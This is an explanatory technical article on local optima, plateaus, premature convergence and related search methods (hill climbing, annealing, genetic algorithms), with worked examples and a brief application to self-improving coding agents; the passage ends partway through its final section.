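# Local optima and premature convergence in self-improving systems

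## What it means for a search to get stuck

A self-improving system is a computer program that changes itself and keeps the changes that make it better by some measure. It may rewrite its source code, adjust the numerical parameters of a neural network inside it, or alter how it looks for further changes. Local optima and premature convergence are two ways for such a system to stop improving while better versions of it still exist. Both terms come from the study of search, the part of computer science and mathematics concerned with finding a good candidate among too many to examine one by one. They also apply to self-improvement because a program that tries out changes to itself is searching the set of programs it could become.

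### Candidates, criteria and moves

Describing a search takes three things. The *search space* is the set of all candidates, such as every possible delivery route or every program up to a certain length. The *criterion* is the rule the search uses to score candidates or decide which to keep, also called the objective, fitness function or utility function. The *neighbourhood* of a candidate is the set of candidates the search can reach from it in one step. Sánchez-Díaz and Mengshoel (2025), in *Visualizing Multimodality in Combinatorial Search Landscapes*, write the space, criterion and neighbourhood as (X, f, N) and call the triple a landscape. If the candidates are strings of zeros and ones, a common choice is to count two strings as neighbours when they differ in exactly one digit. A string of 18 digits then has 18 neighbours, in a space of 262,144 strings.

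Hill climbing, the simplest way to search, scores all the neighbours of the current candidate, moves to the best of them if it beats the current one, and otherwise stops. *A Tutorial on Variable Neighborhood Search* (Hansen and Mladenović, 2003) calls the same procedure steepest descent because it looks for the lowest value rather than the highest.

A *global optimum* is a candidate x* with f(x*) ≥ f(x) for every x in the space. A *local optimum* is a candidate x with f(x) ≥ f(y) for every y in its neighbourhood N(x). Every global optimum is also a local optimum, but when people complain of local optima, they mean candidates that are at least as good as all their neighbours but worse than something elsewhere in the space.

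### Six positions in a row

Suppose a search space has six candidates in a row, with heights 2, 5, 3, 4, 9 and 6, and each step moves one place left or right. A climber that starts at the first position moves up to the 5 and stops there, because the heights on either side are 2 and 3. From the third position, it can move to the 5 or the 4, so it takes the 5 and stops there too. From the fourth position, it can move to the 3 or the 9, so it takes the 9, which is the global optimum. The first three positions, half of the possible starts, never lead to the 9.

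| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| Final height, steps of one place | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Final height, steps of up to two | 5 | 5 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Final height, steps of up to three | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The *basin of attraction* of an optimum is the set of starting points from which a given search ends at that optimum. With steps of one place, the basin of the 5 consists of the first three positions. Tomassini, Vérel and Ochoa (2012), in *Complex Networks Analysis of Combinatorial Spaces*, point out that when no two neighbours tie, every starting point belongs to exactly one basin. They mapped the basins of some small artificial landscapes by running a hill climber from every string, and the longest strings their computers could handle were about 18 digits. Nobody has such a map for a space of any practical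 size.

Basins also depend on seemingly minor details of the search. A climber that checks the right side first and takes the first improvement it finds would move from the third position to the 4 and go on to the 9.

Longer steps can also change which candidates are local optima. With steps of up to two places, a climber on the 5 can reach only heights 2, 3 and 4, so it stays where it is. With steps of up to three, it can reach the 9 directly, so the 5 is no longer a local optimum. The heights are the same in every row of the table, so whether a candidate is a local optimum also depends on which moves are allowed. Hansen and Mladenović base their method on the fact that a local optimum for one neighbourhood need not be one for another, whereas a global optimum is a local optimum for all of them. Jones (1995) describes this as "one-operator, one-landscape", where an operator is a rule for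 making new candidates from old ones. On that view, a search with several operators moves over several landscapes, even though the criterion stays the same.

K-Means is the usual method for sorting data points into groups so that each point lies close to the centre of its group. It alternates between computing the centres and reassigning each point to the nearest one, until nothing changes. Hansen and Mladenović found that on large problems it can get stuck at very poor groupings, with relative errors sometimes above 100 percent. The results improved greatly when they added a move that relocates a centre to another data point.

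Longer steps make a search check many more candidates, because the neighbourhood grows much faster than the step length. A string of 1,000 binary digits has 1,000 neighbours within one flip, about half a million within two, and about 167 million within three. If the neighbourhood covers the entire space, the only local optima are the global ones, but searching it means checking every possible string.

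The picture of search as climbing comes from the geneticist Sewall Wright, who in 1932 drew the possible gene combinations of a species as a map of peaks and valleys. Gavrilets, in *Navigating the Landscape of Complexity*, says Wright wanted to explain his mathematical theory to a congress of geneticists without the technicalities. Wright wrote that selection would easily carry a species to the nearest peak, but that innumerable higher peaks might lie beyond the valleys. He conceded in the same paper that a true picture would need about 9,000 dimensions. Pigliucci (2008), in *Sewall Wright’s adaptive landscapes*, thinks the map has misled biologists for decades, because intuitions from two dimensions are unreliable in spaces with thousands. A candidate on a line is a local optimum if its two neighbours are lower, but a string of 1,000 binary digits has 1,000 neighbours that all have to be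 lower. Two peaks that look separate on a flat map may also be connected by a ridge along a direction the map leaves out. This doesn't make local optima rare, because the number of candidates also grows with the number of dimensions, but a drawing of two hills is poor evidence that a real search is stuck.

### Four reasons for stopping

Suppose a search has run for a long time and its best score has stopped rising. In evolutionary computation, where programs breed populations of candidates by selection and random variation, people often conclude that the search has fallen into a local optimum. Zhou (2025), in *Stagnation in Evolutionary Algorithms*, correctly argues that this doesn't follow. A flat score has at least four possible causes: a local optimum, a plateau, a loss of variety, and a test that can no longer register improvement. A random search may also just not have found an available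 improving step yet.

To show that a candidate is a local optimum, one has to score all its neighbours and find none better, which is easy when there are 18. If a longer step then finds something better, the optimum was only local. Most evolutionary searches draw new candidates at random and never check every neighbour, so a stall by itself is weak evidence of a local optimum. Zhou ran six such algorithms on three purpose-built functions and stopped each run once the best score had not improved for a set number of generations, between 100 and 1,000. At a true optimum of a smooth function the slope is zero, but for most of the algorithms the slope at the stopping point stayed very large however long Zhou waited. With LSHADE, the best of the six, the slope on one function fell from about 818,000 to about 250 as the wait increased from 100 to 1,000 generations, which suggests that the search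 could still improve. I would not read too much into the size of these numbers, because the functions have extremely fine and steep ripples, and the slope is still steep very close to the bottom of a ripple. The runs may therefore have been close to an optimum even though they had not reached one.

A *plateau* is a region where neighbouring candidates score the same, so the criterion gives no direction. Suppose the six heights are changed to 2, 5, 5, 5, 9 and 6. A climber that accepts only strict improvements now stops at the second position, with a lower neighbour on one side and an equal one on the other. If it may also step sideways, it can wander to the fourth position, which is next to the 9. *NILS* (2012), a paper on factory scheduling, calls a point on a plateau with a better neighbour a *portal*. The sign of a plateau is that the neighbours score the same as the current candidate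 instead of worse, and that progress resumes once the search accepts equal moves. Plateaus are common where the criterion is coarse. If a test records only pass or fail, an edit that repairs half of a fault scores the same as no edit.

Definitions of a local optimum also differ in how they treat ties. By the inequality given above, the second position in the altered row is a local optimum because no neighbour is strictly better. By Tomassini and colleagues' definition it is not, because they require every neighbour to be strictly worse. Diagnosis depends on whether the search can reach a better position by moving through equally good ones.

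Only a search that holds many candidates at once can lose variety. Such a search *converges* when its members become alike, which is desirable at the end of a successful run. *Premature convergence* is the loss of variety before the search has found a good solution, after which it can produce little that is new. For example, if every string in a population has a zero in the third place, recombining those strings cannot put a one there. Usage varies somewhat. *Evolutionary Landscape and Management of Population Diversity* (2015) uses "premature convergence" for settling on an inferior solution and calls the loss of diversity "gene convergence". It warns that a population that has lost diversity may have reached either a local optimum or the global one.

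A search that has lost variety need not have reached any optimum. Zhou proves this with two candidates that each move a fraction α of the way towards the other at every step. Each step multiplies the gap between them by 1 − 2α, so they converge on the same point for any α between 0 and 1. If α is one quarter, the gap halves at every step, and candidates that start at 0 and 10 converge on 5. The calculation doesn't use the criterion, so the score at 5 could be anything. Detecting lost variety therefore requires measuring how much the candidates differ, then adding new, unrelated ones without changing the moves or the criterion. If the search starts improving again, it had lacked variety.

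A search can also get stuck because its test can no longer register improvement. The search may still be producing better candidates but have no way to select them. A criterion's *ceiling* is the level beyond which it can't tell a better candidate from a worse one. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) study this problem in benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare AI models. They call a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are near the highest level the benchmark allows. If one model answers 97 of 100 questions correctly and another answers 95, the standard error of the difference is √(0.97·0.03/100 + 0.95·0.05/100), or about 2.8 percentage points. The gap would have to exceed about 5.4 points to be statistically significant at the usual 95 percent level, so a two-point gap could easily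 be due to chance.

Akhtar and colleagues judged nearly half of 60 language-model benchmarks saturated, but that figure depends heavily on their method. By default, their formula uses the square root of the number of questions, which greatly widens the margin. When they used the actual number, fewer than one benchmark in five kept its grade on their five-step scale, though the ranking of the benchmarks hardly changed. They also distinguish saturation from stagnation, in which the top models tie well below the maximum score. Stagnation can come from the models, from noise or from an insensitive test, and leaderboard scores alone are often not enough to identify the cause. A harder test can help, because if candidates that tied on the old test score differently on the new one, the old test was too insensitive to show the difference.

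It makes sense to check for a ceiling first, since the other three diagnoses all depend on comparing scores.

### When the candidates are versions of the searcher

A self-improving system proposes a change to itself, tests the changed version against a criterion, and keeps or rejects it. The surviving version then repeats the process. One example is a coding agent, which is a language model together with a program that lets it read files, edit them and run commands. The agent can edit that program's source code, run the edited version on a set of programming tasks, and adopt the edit if the new version solves more of them. Each complete version of the agent is a candidate, and its neighbourhood is all the versions it could produce in one round. Nobody can list all those versions, so any claim that the agent has reached a local optimum rests on a sample of the edits it might have made.

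A self-improving system may also change the part of itself that proposes changes. In ordinary hill climbing the step length is the same at every position, but in such a system it is part of the position and can change with each modification. For example, two versions could both stand at height 5 in the original row, one able to propose changes of only one place and the other changes of up to three. They get the same score on the test, but the first is stuck and the second can reach the 9 in one step. A modification can also raise the score while shortening the steps the system can take next.

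A *fixed criterion* stays the same throughout the search, as when an agent faces the same tasks in every round. A *moving criterion* changes during the search, for instance because the system plays against opponents that are also improving, because harder tasks replace solved ones, because the evaluator learns too, or because the search rewards results that differ from those it has already found. A change in the criterion can remove a local optimum even if the available moves stay the same. If the third and fourth heights in the row rose from 3 and 4 to 6 and 7, a climber stuck on the 5 could walk to the 9 one place at a time. But scores from different stages of such a search are not directly comparable, because a rising score may reflect a better system or only an easier test.

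## Why local search stops near its starting point

When the criterion and neighbourhood stay fixed, where a local search ends depends mostly on where it starts. In hill climbing, every move strictly raises the score, so the search never returns to a candidate it has left, and in a finite space it must eventually halt. Each move depends only on the current candidate, so two climbs that reach the same candidate will end in the same place if they break ties the same way.

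Gradient descent does the same job when the candidates are lists of real numbers, such as the parameters of a neural network. Its criterion is usually a *loss*, on which lower is better. At each step the method computes the gradient ∇L(θ), which is the list of slopes of the loss L with respect to each parameter in θ, and moves a short way downhill:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

The learning rate η sets the length of the step. The method stops moving where every slope is zero. In practice, people stop it when the slopes are very small or the computing budget runs out.

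The loss x⁴/4 − x³/3 − x², which has a single parameter x and slope x(x + 1)(x − 2), has a shallow minimum of about −0.42 at x = −1 and a deep one of about −2.67 at x = 2, with a local maximum between them at x = 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent starting at x = 0.1 moves to about 0.12 and continues to the deep minimum, while a start at x = −0.1 moves to about −0.12 and continues to the shallow one. Raising the learning rate after the search has settled at x = −1 doesn't help, because the slope there is zero and so the step is zero at any learning rate. Random noise can help, and most neural-network training has some because it estimates the gradient from a small sample of the data at each step.

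### Ten blocks and 113,000 restarts

The *trap function* makes it easy to measure how much a local search's result depends on its starting point. *Revisiting Evolutionary Algorithms with On-the-Fly Population Size Adjustment* credits the function to Deb and Goldberg (1993). In the four-bit version, the string 1111 scores 4, and every other string scores 3 minus its number of ones.

| Number of ones | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
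|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Number of strings | 1 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Where steepest ascent ends | 0000 | 0000 | 0000 | 1111 | 1111 |

A climber that flips one bit at a time reaches 1111 from any string with three ones, because 1111 is a neighbour of that string and scores higher than its other neighbours. From a string with two ones, adding a one lowers the score from 1 to 0, while removing a one raises it to 2, so the climber moves towards 0000. Only 5 of the 16 possible starts lead to 1111. The function is deceptive because nearly everywhere a higher score means a string further from the best one. Deceptive criteria also occur in experiments with simulated robots.

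The score of a 40-bit string made of ten such blocks is the sum of the blocks' scores. The blocks don't affect one another, so a random start leads to the best string with probability (5/16)¹⁰, or about 9 in a million. The obvious remedy is *random restarts*, which means climbing again from a new random string and keeping the best result. Finding the best string this way takes about 113,000 restarts on average with ten blocks and about 12.7 billion with twenty, because doubling the number of blocks squares the number of restarts.

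A climb flips 12.5 of the 40 bits on average before it halts, whereas the best string is on average 20 flips from a random start. It can halt at any of 1,024 strings, one for each way of filling the ten blocks with 0000 or 1111. *A Multifactorial Optimization Paradigm for Linkage Tree Genetic Algorithm* (2020) gives the number of inferior optima as 2ᵐ − 1 for m blocks. On average, about three blocks end at 1111, for a total score of about 33 out of 40. Restarts fail because they discard those three blocks and make every bit random again.

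Someone who knew the block boundaries could try all 16 patterns in each block, which takes 160 evaluations in total. A method that combines parts of different strings can exploit some of that structure without being given the boundaries. *Revisiting Evolutionary Algorithms* describes one run in which a population-based search on twenty four-bit traps found the best string after about 149,000 evaluations.

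A climber that checks neighbours in random order and takes the first improvement, rather than the best, does much worse. From a string with three ones, all four neighbours are improvements but only one is 1111, so the chance of success per block falls from 5/16 to 2/16. With ten blocks, it needs about a billion restarts.

### The price of a jump

A climber at 0000 can reach a better string only by flipping all four bits at once. *Analyzing the Runtime of the Gene-pool Optimal Mixing Evolutionary Algorithm* (2024) notes that such a jump becomes exponentially less likely as the blocks get longer. The standard benchmark for the difficulty of such jumps is the *Jump function*, which Droste, Jansen and Wegener introduced in 2002. Its score rises with the number of ones over most of the space, but is very low in a gap just before the all-ones string.

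Doerr, Le and colleagues (2017), in *Fast Genetic Algorithms*, study this problem with a very simple evolutionary search. The search starts from a random string of bits. At each step it copies the string, flips each bit of the copy independently with probability p, called the mutation rate, and keeps the copy unless it scores worse. With 50 bits and a gap of four, a string with 46 ones scores 50, strings with 47, 48 and 49 ones score 3, 2 and 1, and the goal, the all-ones string, scores 54. The search soon reaches 46 ones. It may then drift among the 230,300 strings with exactly 46 ones, but drifting brings it no closer to the goal because each of them is four flips away.

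To cross the gap, the search has to flip the four remaining zeros and leave the 46 ones alone. If each bit flips with probability p, the chance of this is p⁴(1 − p)⁴⁶. At the usual mutation rate of one flip per string, p = 1/50, the chance is about 6.3 in 100 million, so one jump takes about 16 million tries on average. If each try took a minute, as testing a whole program easily might, the wait would be about 30 years. Each further bit in the gap multiplies the wait by 49.

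This search can't get permanently stuck, because every string has some chance of turning into every other. A local optimum only delays it, and whether the delay matters depends on the resources each try takes.

Droste, Jansen and Wegener proved that for n bits and a gap of m, the expected number of tries grows like nᵐ + n log n, up to constant factors. The n log n term counts the tries needed for the climb, and the nᵐ term counts those needed to jump the gap. With a gap of four, doubling n means the jump takes about 16 times as many tries. Keeping more candidates doesn't remove the problem if mutation is still the only source of new ones. *Runtime Analysis of a Heavy-Tailed (1+(λ,λ)) Genetic Algorithm on Jump Functions* (2020) cites proofs that common mutation-only searches need at least on the order of nᵐ tries, whatever their population size.

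Much of the wait comes from tries that flip the wrong number of bits. A search that always flipped exactly four bits would need only 230,300 tries on average. Raising the mutation rate to 4/50 makes four-bit flips more common but ordinary small improvements rarer. Doerr and colleagues instead propose *heavy-tailed* mutation, which draws a new rate at random for every try. The rate is α/n, where α is a whole number whose probability falls off as a power of α, so most tries change little but large changes remain reasonably common. The table gives the average number of tries for 50 bits, computed from their formulas with an exponent of 1.5.

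| Mutation rate | Tries to flip one particular bit alone | Tries to flip four particular bits alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 135 | 15.8 million |
| 4/50 | 740 | 1.1 million |
| Heavy-tailed | 220 | 3.7 million |

The heavy-tailed rule is best at neither task, but it can be used without knowing the gap in advance. A fixed rate has to be close to m/n to do well, and Doerr and colleagues prove that being off by a constant percentage slows the search by a factor that grows exponentially with m. Their rule slows it by only a factor that grows as a small power of m. In their experiments with a gap of eight, it was at least 2,000 times faster than the usual rate at every string length they tried, from 20 to 150. For any given gap, however, the running time still grows just as quickly with n, so long jumps remain slow even though heavy-tailed mutation speeds them up. Researchers working on continuous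 problems have also doubted its general usefulness, because a long step in a random direction rarely lands anywhere good when there are many directions.

### Accepting worse candidates

Another way across a gap is to walk through it. *Simulated annealing*, named after the slow cooling of a solid until it settles into a low-energy state, does this by sometimes accepting a worse candidate. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis (1992), in *Simulated Annealing*, describe the procedure. The search picks a random neighbour of its current candidate. If the neighbour is at least as good, the search moves there. If it is worse, the search moves there anyway with probability

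exp(−loss/T),

where the loss is the drop in score and T is a number called the temperature. For a loss of 2 this probability is about 0.14 at T = 1, 0.018 at T = 0.5 and 0.0003 at T = 0.25. The search begins hot, when it wanders almost freely, and cools until it accepts hardly anything but improvements.

Hajek (1988) showed in *Cooling Schedules for Optimal Annealing* how slowly simulated annealing must cool to converge to a global optimum. The depth of a local optimum is the smallest drop in score the search must accept to reach a better solution, and d* is the depth of the deepest local optimum that isn't global. If the temperature at step t is c/log(1 + t), the probability that the search is at a global optimum tends to 1 if and only if c is at least d*.

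The row of six heights in the previous section (2, 5, 3, 4, 9, 6) shows where the condition comes from. To leave the 5 for the 9, the search has to step down to the 3, so the depth is 2. Under Hajek's schedule, the probability of accepting that step at time t is exp(−2 log(1 + t)/c), which equals (1 + t)^(−2/c). With c = 2, this is 1/(1 + t), and the sum over all t is infinite, so the search will eventually leave the 5. With c = 1, it is 1/(1 + t)², and the sum is only about 0.64 even if the search proposes the step every time, so the search may well stay on the 5 forever.

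Annealing has an advantage over restarts on the trap blocks. Going from 0000 to 1111 means passing through a score of 0, so the depth is 3. It stays 3 with ten blocks or twenty because the search can repair one block at a time and keep the rest. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis report a similar example from Hajek, made of N separate small problems. At a well-chosen temperature, annealing's expected time grows only as a power of N, so it is faster than both exhaustive search and repeated climbing from random starts.

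Cooling takes much longer when local optima are deeper. Under Hajek's schedule, the search needs about exp(c/T) steps to cool to temperature T. With a depth of 10, it takes about 485 million steps to reach T = 0.5. Halving the temperature squares that number, to about 2.4 × 10¹⁷ steps, or roughly 7,500 years at a million steps per second. A search stopped early is still at a high temperature and still moving among inferior candidates. *Fast PAC Global Optimization via Restarted Langevin* (2026) reports similar growth for a continuous version of annealing, with a running time exponential in the inverse of the tolerated error.

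Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis point out that the constants in annealing's guarantee are often larger than the number of candidates, so the theory can't establish that annealing beats checking every candidate in turn. A random walk that uses the score only to record the best candidate so far has a better guarantee over very long runs.

Practitioners usually multiply the temperature by a constant slightly below 1 at regular intervals. This cools much too fast for Hajek's condition, so the search eventually freezes wherever it happens to be. The results can still be good. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis review experiments on the travelling-salesman problem, where the goal is to find the shortest tour through a set of cities. Annealing consistently beat repeated local search with simple moves, but it consistently lost to the Lin–Kernighan method, which decides at each step how many links of the tour to change.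 This suggests that a well-designed neighbourhood can help more than accepting worse solutions.

### Do large neural networks have this problem?

The success of modern neural networks is a serious objection to worrying about local optima. Gradient descent from random starting points mostly produces good results, even in networks with billions of parameters. If descent rarely gets stuck in such large spaces, perhaps the traps above are artefacts of small, contrived examples.

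The classic explanation involves *saddle points*, where all the slopes are zero but the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) argued in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* that saddle points, rather than bad local minima, were the main obstacle in high dimensions. For a point with zero slope to be a minimum, the loss has to curve upwards in every direction. If each direction independently had an even chance of curving upwards, the chance that all of them did would be about one in a million with 20 directions and negligible with thousands. The directions are not independent, so the paper relies on results from statistical physics about random functions. In those functions, almost all points of zero slope with high loss are saddles, and the local minima have a loss close to that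 of the global minimum.

Dauphin and colleagues tested the prediction on small networks with one hidden layer, trained to classify shrunken images. At points where the loss had zero slope, they found that the higher the loss, the larger the share of directions in which it curved downwards. This agrees with the theory, though these networks are much simpler than the systems people build now.

A saddle can look much like a local minimum. Suppose gradient descent starts at x = 1, y = 0.001 on the loss 5x² − y², with a learning rate of 0.05. Each step halves x and multiplies y by 1.1. From the fifth step to the 48th, the loss stays within 0.01 of zero, and the search appears to have finished. By the 73rd step, with no change to the method, the loss has dropped below −1 and is falling fast. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes training as having similar slow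 passages near saddles followed by rapid change, and notes that in networks with only linear units, the length of the plateaus depends on the starting point.

Even when saddles vastly outnumber minima, nearly every run can still end in a bad minimum. An example is the sum of ten copies of the one-parameter loss from the beginning of this section, each with its own parameter. The sum has 59,049 points where all slopes are zero, and 58,024 of them are saddles. It also has 1,024 minima, but only one is global, and gradient descent reaches it only if all ten parameters start on the correct side of zero. The optimistic conclusion therefore also needs the second part of the argument, that minima tend to be about equally good. This is true of random functions but may not hold for a given network.

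In *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026) found that local search often fails in small networks but succeeds much more often when the network is slightly larger. They trained a "student" network to imitate a fixed "teacher" with 17 hidden units. A student of the same size can copy the teacher exactly, so any remaining error means that training stopped short of the best solution. At that size, only 13 percent of 10,000 random starts reached zero error. In the failed runs, some student units pointed away from the teacher's units and the others had adjusted to compensate, so no small change to the weights would reduce the error. The success rate rose to 59 percent with one extra unit and 99.6 percent with two. In a second set of runs, ordinary gradient descent with two extra units succeeded 77.5 percent of the time, so it is clearer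 that extra units help than how much they help.

Widening a network doesn't always remove its bad local minima. In *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections*, Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026) construct a teacher with two inputs and three hidden units for which a bad local minimum exists at every student width from three upwards. Under certain conditions on the weights, adding a direct linear connection from input to output eliminates such minima. Their theorem doesn't establish how often training would end in one.

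Some apparent minima are actually long channels where the loss keeps falling, but extremely slowly. Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025) found in *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* that training often ends in these channels, along which the output weights of two or more units grow without limit. The losses there were similar to those at ordinary minima, so a network in a channel is not necessarily worse off.

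The objection is mostly right about networks much larger than their task requires, although the direct measurements come from small networks. Bad minima exist, but spare capacity makes training unlikely to end in one. Gradient descent can still be slow, and a low loss doesn't imply that training has moved the model far. Language models trained on their own outputs, for example, tend to stay near the model they started from.

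### Why programs are different

Little of this applies to a system that improves itself by editing its source code. A search can leave a saddle because an arbitrarily small step in some direction lowers the loss, and gradient descent follows that direction once it is slightly off the saddle. Source code can't be changed by an arbitrarily small amount, so there is no gradient between two versions for a search to follow. The smallest edit replaces one character, and the edited program may behave exactly as before or fail to run.

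Extra dimensions also help less when there is no gradient. Computing the gradient of a neural network takes about as much compute as a few evaluations of the loss, and it gives the slope for every parameter at once. To learn whether an edit to a program helps, one generally has to make the edit and run the tests. A longer program has more edits that might improve it, but also more edits to search through. If one edit in a million is an improvement, the program is not at a local optimum, but a search that picks edits at random will still need about a million tests to find one.

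Spare capacity also works differently in programs than in neural networks. Huang and colleagues' extra unit can begin with almost no effect on the output, and gradient descent then adjusts it in whatever direction reduces the error. The nearest equivalent in a program is a new function that nothing calls yet. Neither adding the function nor editing it changes the score until another part of the program uses it, so the search is on a plateau where test results can't guide what the function should contain.

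A repair that needs several coordinated edits, each harmful by itself, requires crossing a gap like the one in the Jump function. The constructed examples show that such gaps are possible, but how common they are in real programs is an empirical question that the saddle-point argument doesn't settle. *Scalability of Genetic Programming and Probabilistic Incremental Program Evolution* adapts the trap function to genetic programming, which breeds programs by recombining their parts, and predicts that the standard method will fail as the problem grows. A language model, however, can use some knowledge of how edits fit together to change four places at once, so it may make the jump in far fewer tries than the 16 million blind ones above.

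### What "no free lunch" implies

People sometimes cite the *no-free-lunch theorem* for search, which Wolpert and Macready published in 1997, to argue that no search method, and so no self-improving system, can be generally better than any other. Igel and Toussaint give a sharper version in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. For a finite set of equally likely criteria, all search methods perform equally well on average if and only if the set is *closed under permutation*, which means that shuffling the scores among the candidates always produces a criterion in the set. The comparison counts only the distinct candidates a method has scored.

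The six heights can be arranged in 720 ways, and this set of arrangements is closed under permutation. Across all of them, any method that never scores the same position twice takes an average of 3.5 evaluations to find the 9. Whether the method climbs, descends or picks at random makes no difference, because the heights it has seen carry no information about which remaining position holds the 9.

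The theorem implies that a search method has an advantage only when it suits its problems. The trap blocks are an extreme case. A method that first moves to the worst neighbour until it can get no lower, then climbs, solves all ten blocks from every start, because its descent leaves each block with exactly three ones. On the original row of six heights, the same method ends on the 9 from only one of the six starts, while ordinary climbing does so from three.

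The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't imply that all search methods are equally good on the problems people care about. In most practical problems, similar candidates tend to score alike, at least somewhat, and shuffling the scores destroys that tendency. Igel and Toussaint note that sets of problems closed under permutation are a negligible fraction of all possible sets, and that the classes of problems met in practice are unlikely to be among them. For criteria defined on the real numbers, *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) concludes that such theorems hold only in a few extreme cases. A system can therefore get better at searching by changing its method, as long as its future tasks share some structure with those on which it tested the change.

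## How a population converges too early

Random restarts are wasteful because each one throws away the blocks that earlier climbs solved. A *genetic algorithm* instead keeps a population of candidates and builds new ones from parts of old ones. For the ten trap blocks of the previous section, each random string has a 1 in 16 chance of having 1111 in a given block, so a population of a hundred has all ten correct blocks somewhere among its strings about 98 percent of the time. The algorithm can still fail, because it may lose a correct block before combining it with the other nine.

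### One generation

A simple genetic algorithm turns a hundred 40-bit strings into the next hundred in four steps.

1. *Selection.* The algorithm draws two strings at random and copies the one with the higher score into a pool of parents. It holds a hundred of these tournaments.
2. *Recombination.* It pairs up the parents, cuts both members of a pair at the same random place and swaps the tails, which gives two children.
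3. *Mutation.* It flips each bit of each child with probability 1/40, or one bit per child on average.
4. *Replacement.* The hundred children take the place of the old population. Many versions also carry over the best old string unchanged.

If one parent has 1111 only in the first block and the other only in the last, any cut between those blocks produces a child with both. A lone hill climber can't combine solutions this way. Recombination can also break up a 1111 block, since 3 of the 39 possible cuts fall inside any given block.

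In the genetic terms commonly used here, each position in the string is a *gene*, and each value it can take is an *allele*. A population has lost an allele when none of its members carries it.

### How fast the best candidate takes over

Selection reduces variety because the population has a fixed size, so every extra copy of a good string displaces some other string. Goldberg and Deb, in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, measured how quickly this happens using the *takeover time*. Günter Rudolph defines it as the expected number of iterations until copies of the best candidate fill a population that started with only one. This calculation assumes that selection acts without recombination or mutation.

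For tournaments of size s, let Q be the share of the population that is not the best string. A tournament produces a string from this group only if all s entrants belong to it, so Q becomes Qˢ in the next generation. The share starts at 1 − 1/n in a population of n, and after t generations it is (1 − 1/n) raised to the power sᵗ. Goldberg and Deb count the takeover as complete when only one other string is left, so that Q = 1/n. Solving for t gives approximately

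t* = (ln n + ln ln n) / ln s.

For 100 strings and tournaments of two, this is (4.61 + 1.53)/0.69, or about nine generations.

| Generation | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the best string, percent | 1 | 4 | 15 | 47 | 72 | 92 | 99 |

Tournaments of eight shorten the takeover to three generations. If each string's chance of becoming a parent is instead proportional to its score, and the scores are spread evenly between zero and the maximum, Goldberg and Deb's formula gives about 460 generations. Genitor, an algorithm by Darrell Whitley that always deletes the worst member, can take as little as 2.3 generations. Goldberg and Deb suspect that the resulting premature convergence led Whitley to try very large populations and several populations at once.

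A fast takeover is harmful when the best string is not yet very good. On the trap blocks, the best of a hundred random strings typically scores around 22 out of 40, while a single hill climb averages 33. Selection alone would fill the population with that string in nine generations. In a real run, recombination and mutation produce better strings in the meantime, and these start takeovers of their own. Goldberg and Deb therefore treat the takeover time as a rough guide to how long an algorithm can run before mutation becomes its main way of exploring.

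A takeover also spreads whatever else the winning string contains. If a string has eight blocks right and the ninth wrong, its copies spread the wrong ninth block to the whole population, and the correct version disappears with the strings that held it. The correct version of a gene is most likely to be lost this way when the gene has a small effect on the score, because it adds too little to keep the strings that carry it from being replaced.

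### Losing variety by chance

A population loses variety even where the criterion has no preference. Suppose both alleles of a gene score the same and each child copies a parent chosen at random from N members. Two children have the same parent with probability 1/N, and in that case they can't differ. The chance that two members differ at this gene therefore falls, on average, by a fraction 1/N in each generation:

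D(t) = D(0) · (1 − 1/N)ᵗ.

In a population of 100, random drift alone halves the expected diversity in about 69 generations. If two alleles start equally common, one of them vanishes after about 139 generations on average. An allele with only one copy has a 37 percent chance of vanishing in the next generation.

This process is *genetic drift*. Gulayeva, Borrego-Díaz and Sancho-Caparrini (2025), in *Analysis of selection noise in genetic algorithms*, also call it selection noise and treat it as a characteristic of the selection method. Stronger selection speeds it up because fewer members become parents. With tournaments of two and no tied scores, the chance that two winners are copies of the same string is about 1 in 75 rather than 1 in 100. A gene with no effect on the score then loses half its diversity in about 52 generations, or sooner if the same families keep winning.

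Chance can eliminate even the best string, because a string that is never drawn for a tournament can't be selected. In a population of a hundred, the chance that the best string is never drawn in a hundred tournaments of two is about 13 percent. This is a good reason to carry the best string over unchanged into the next generation.

Drift also explains why a population doesn't stay spread across two equally good peaks. One peak gains a few members by luck, so it supplies more of the next generation's parents, and eventually the whole population is on that peak. The lecture slides *Evolutionary Computing* state the general rule that a finite population with global mixing and selection ends up around one optimum.

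### Why lost alleles are slow to return

Recombination can restore a lost combination of alleles as long as each allele survives somewhere in the population. Only mutation can restore a lost allele, because recombination copies every bit in a child from the same position in one of its parents. If the whole population has a zero in some position, a mutation rate of 1/40 puts a one there in about 2.5 of the 100 children each generation, so losing a single allele is not a serious problem.

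Losing a four-bit block is much worse, because the population must then make the same four-bit jump as a lone climber. If every string has 0000 where it needs 1111, that jump happens once in 2.56 million children, or about once in 25,600 generations.

Kenneth De Jong's 1975 thesis introduced the usual convention that a gene has converged when 95 percent of the population share the same allele. In a population of 100, up to five members may still carry the other allele, and selection can multiply them if that allele turns out to be useful.

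### Premature or justified?

A converged population may have found the best solution, and diversity figures alone don't distinguish this from premature convergence. Premature convergence is easiest to identify when a better solution is already known. Otherwise, there are several tests, but a negative result on any of them is inconclusive.

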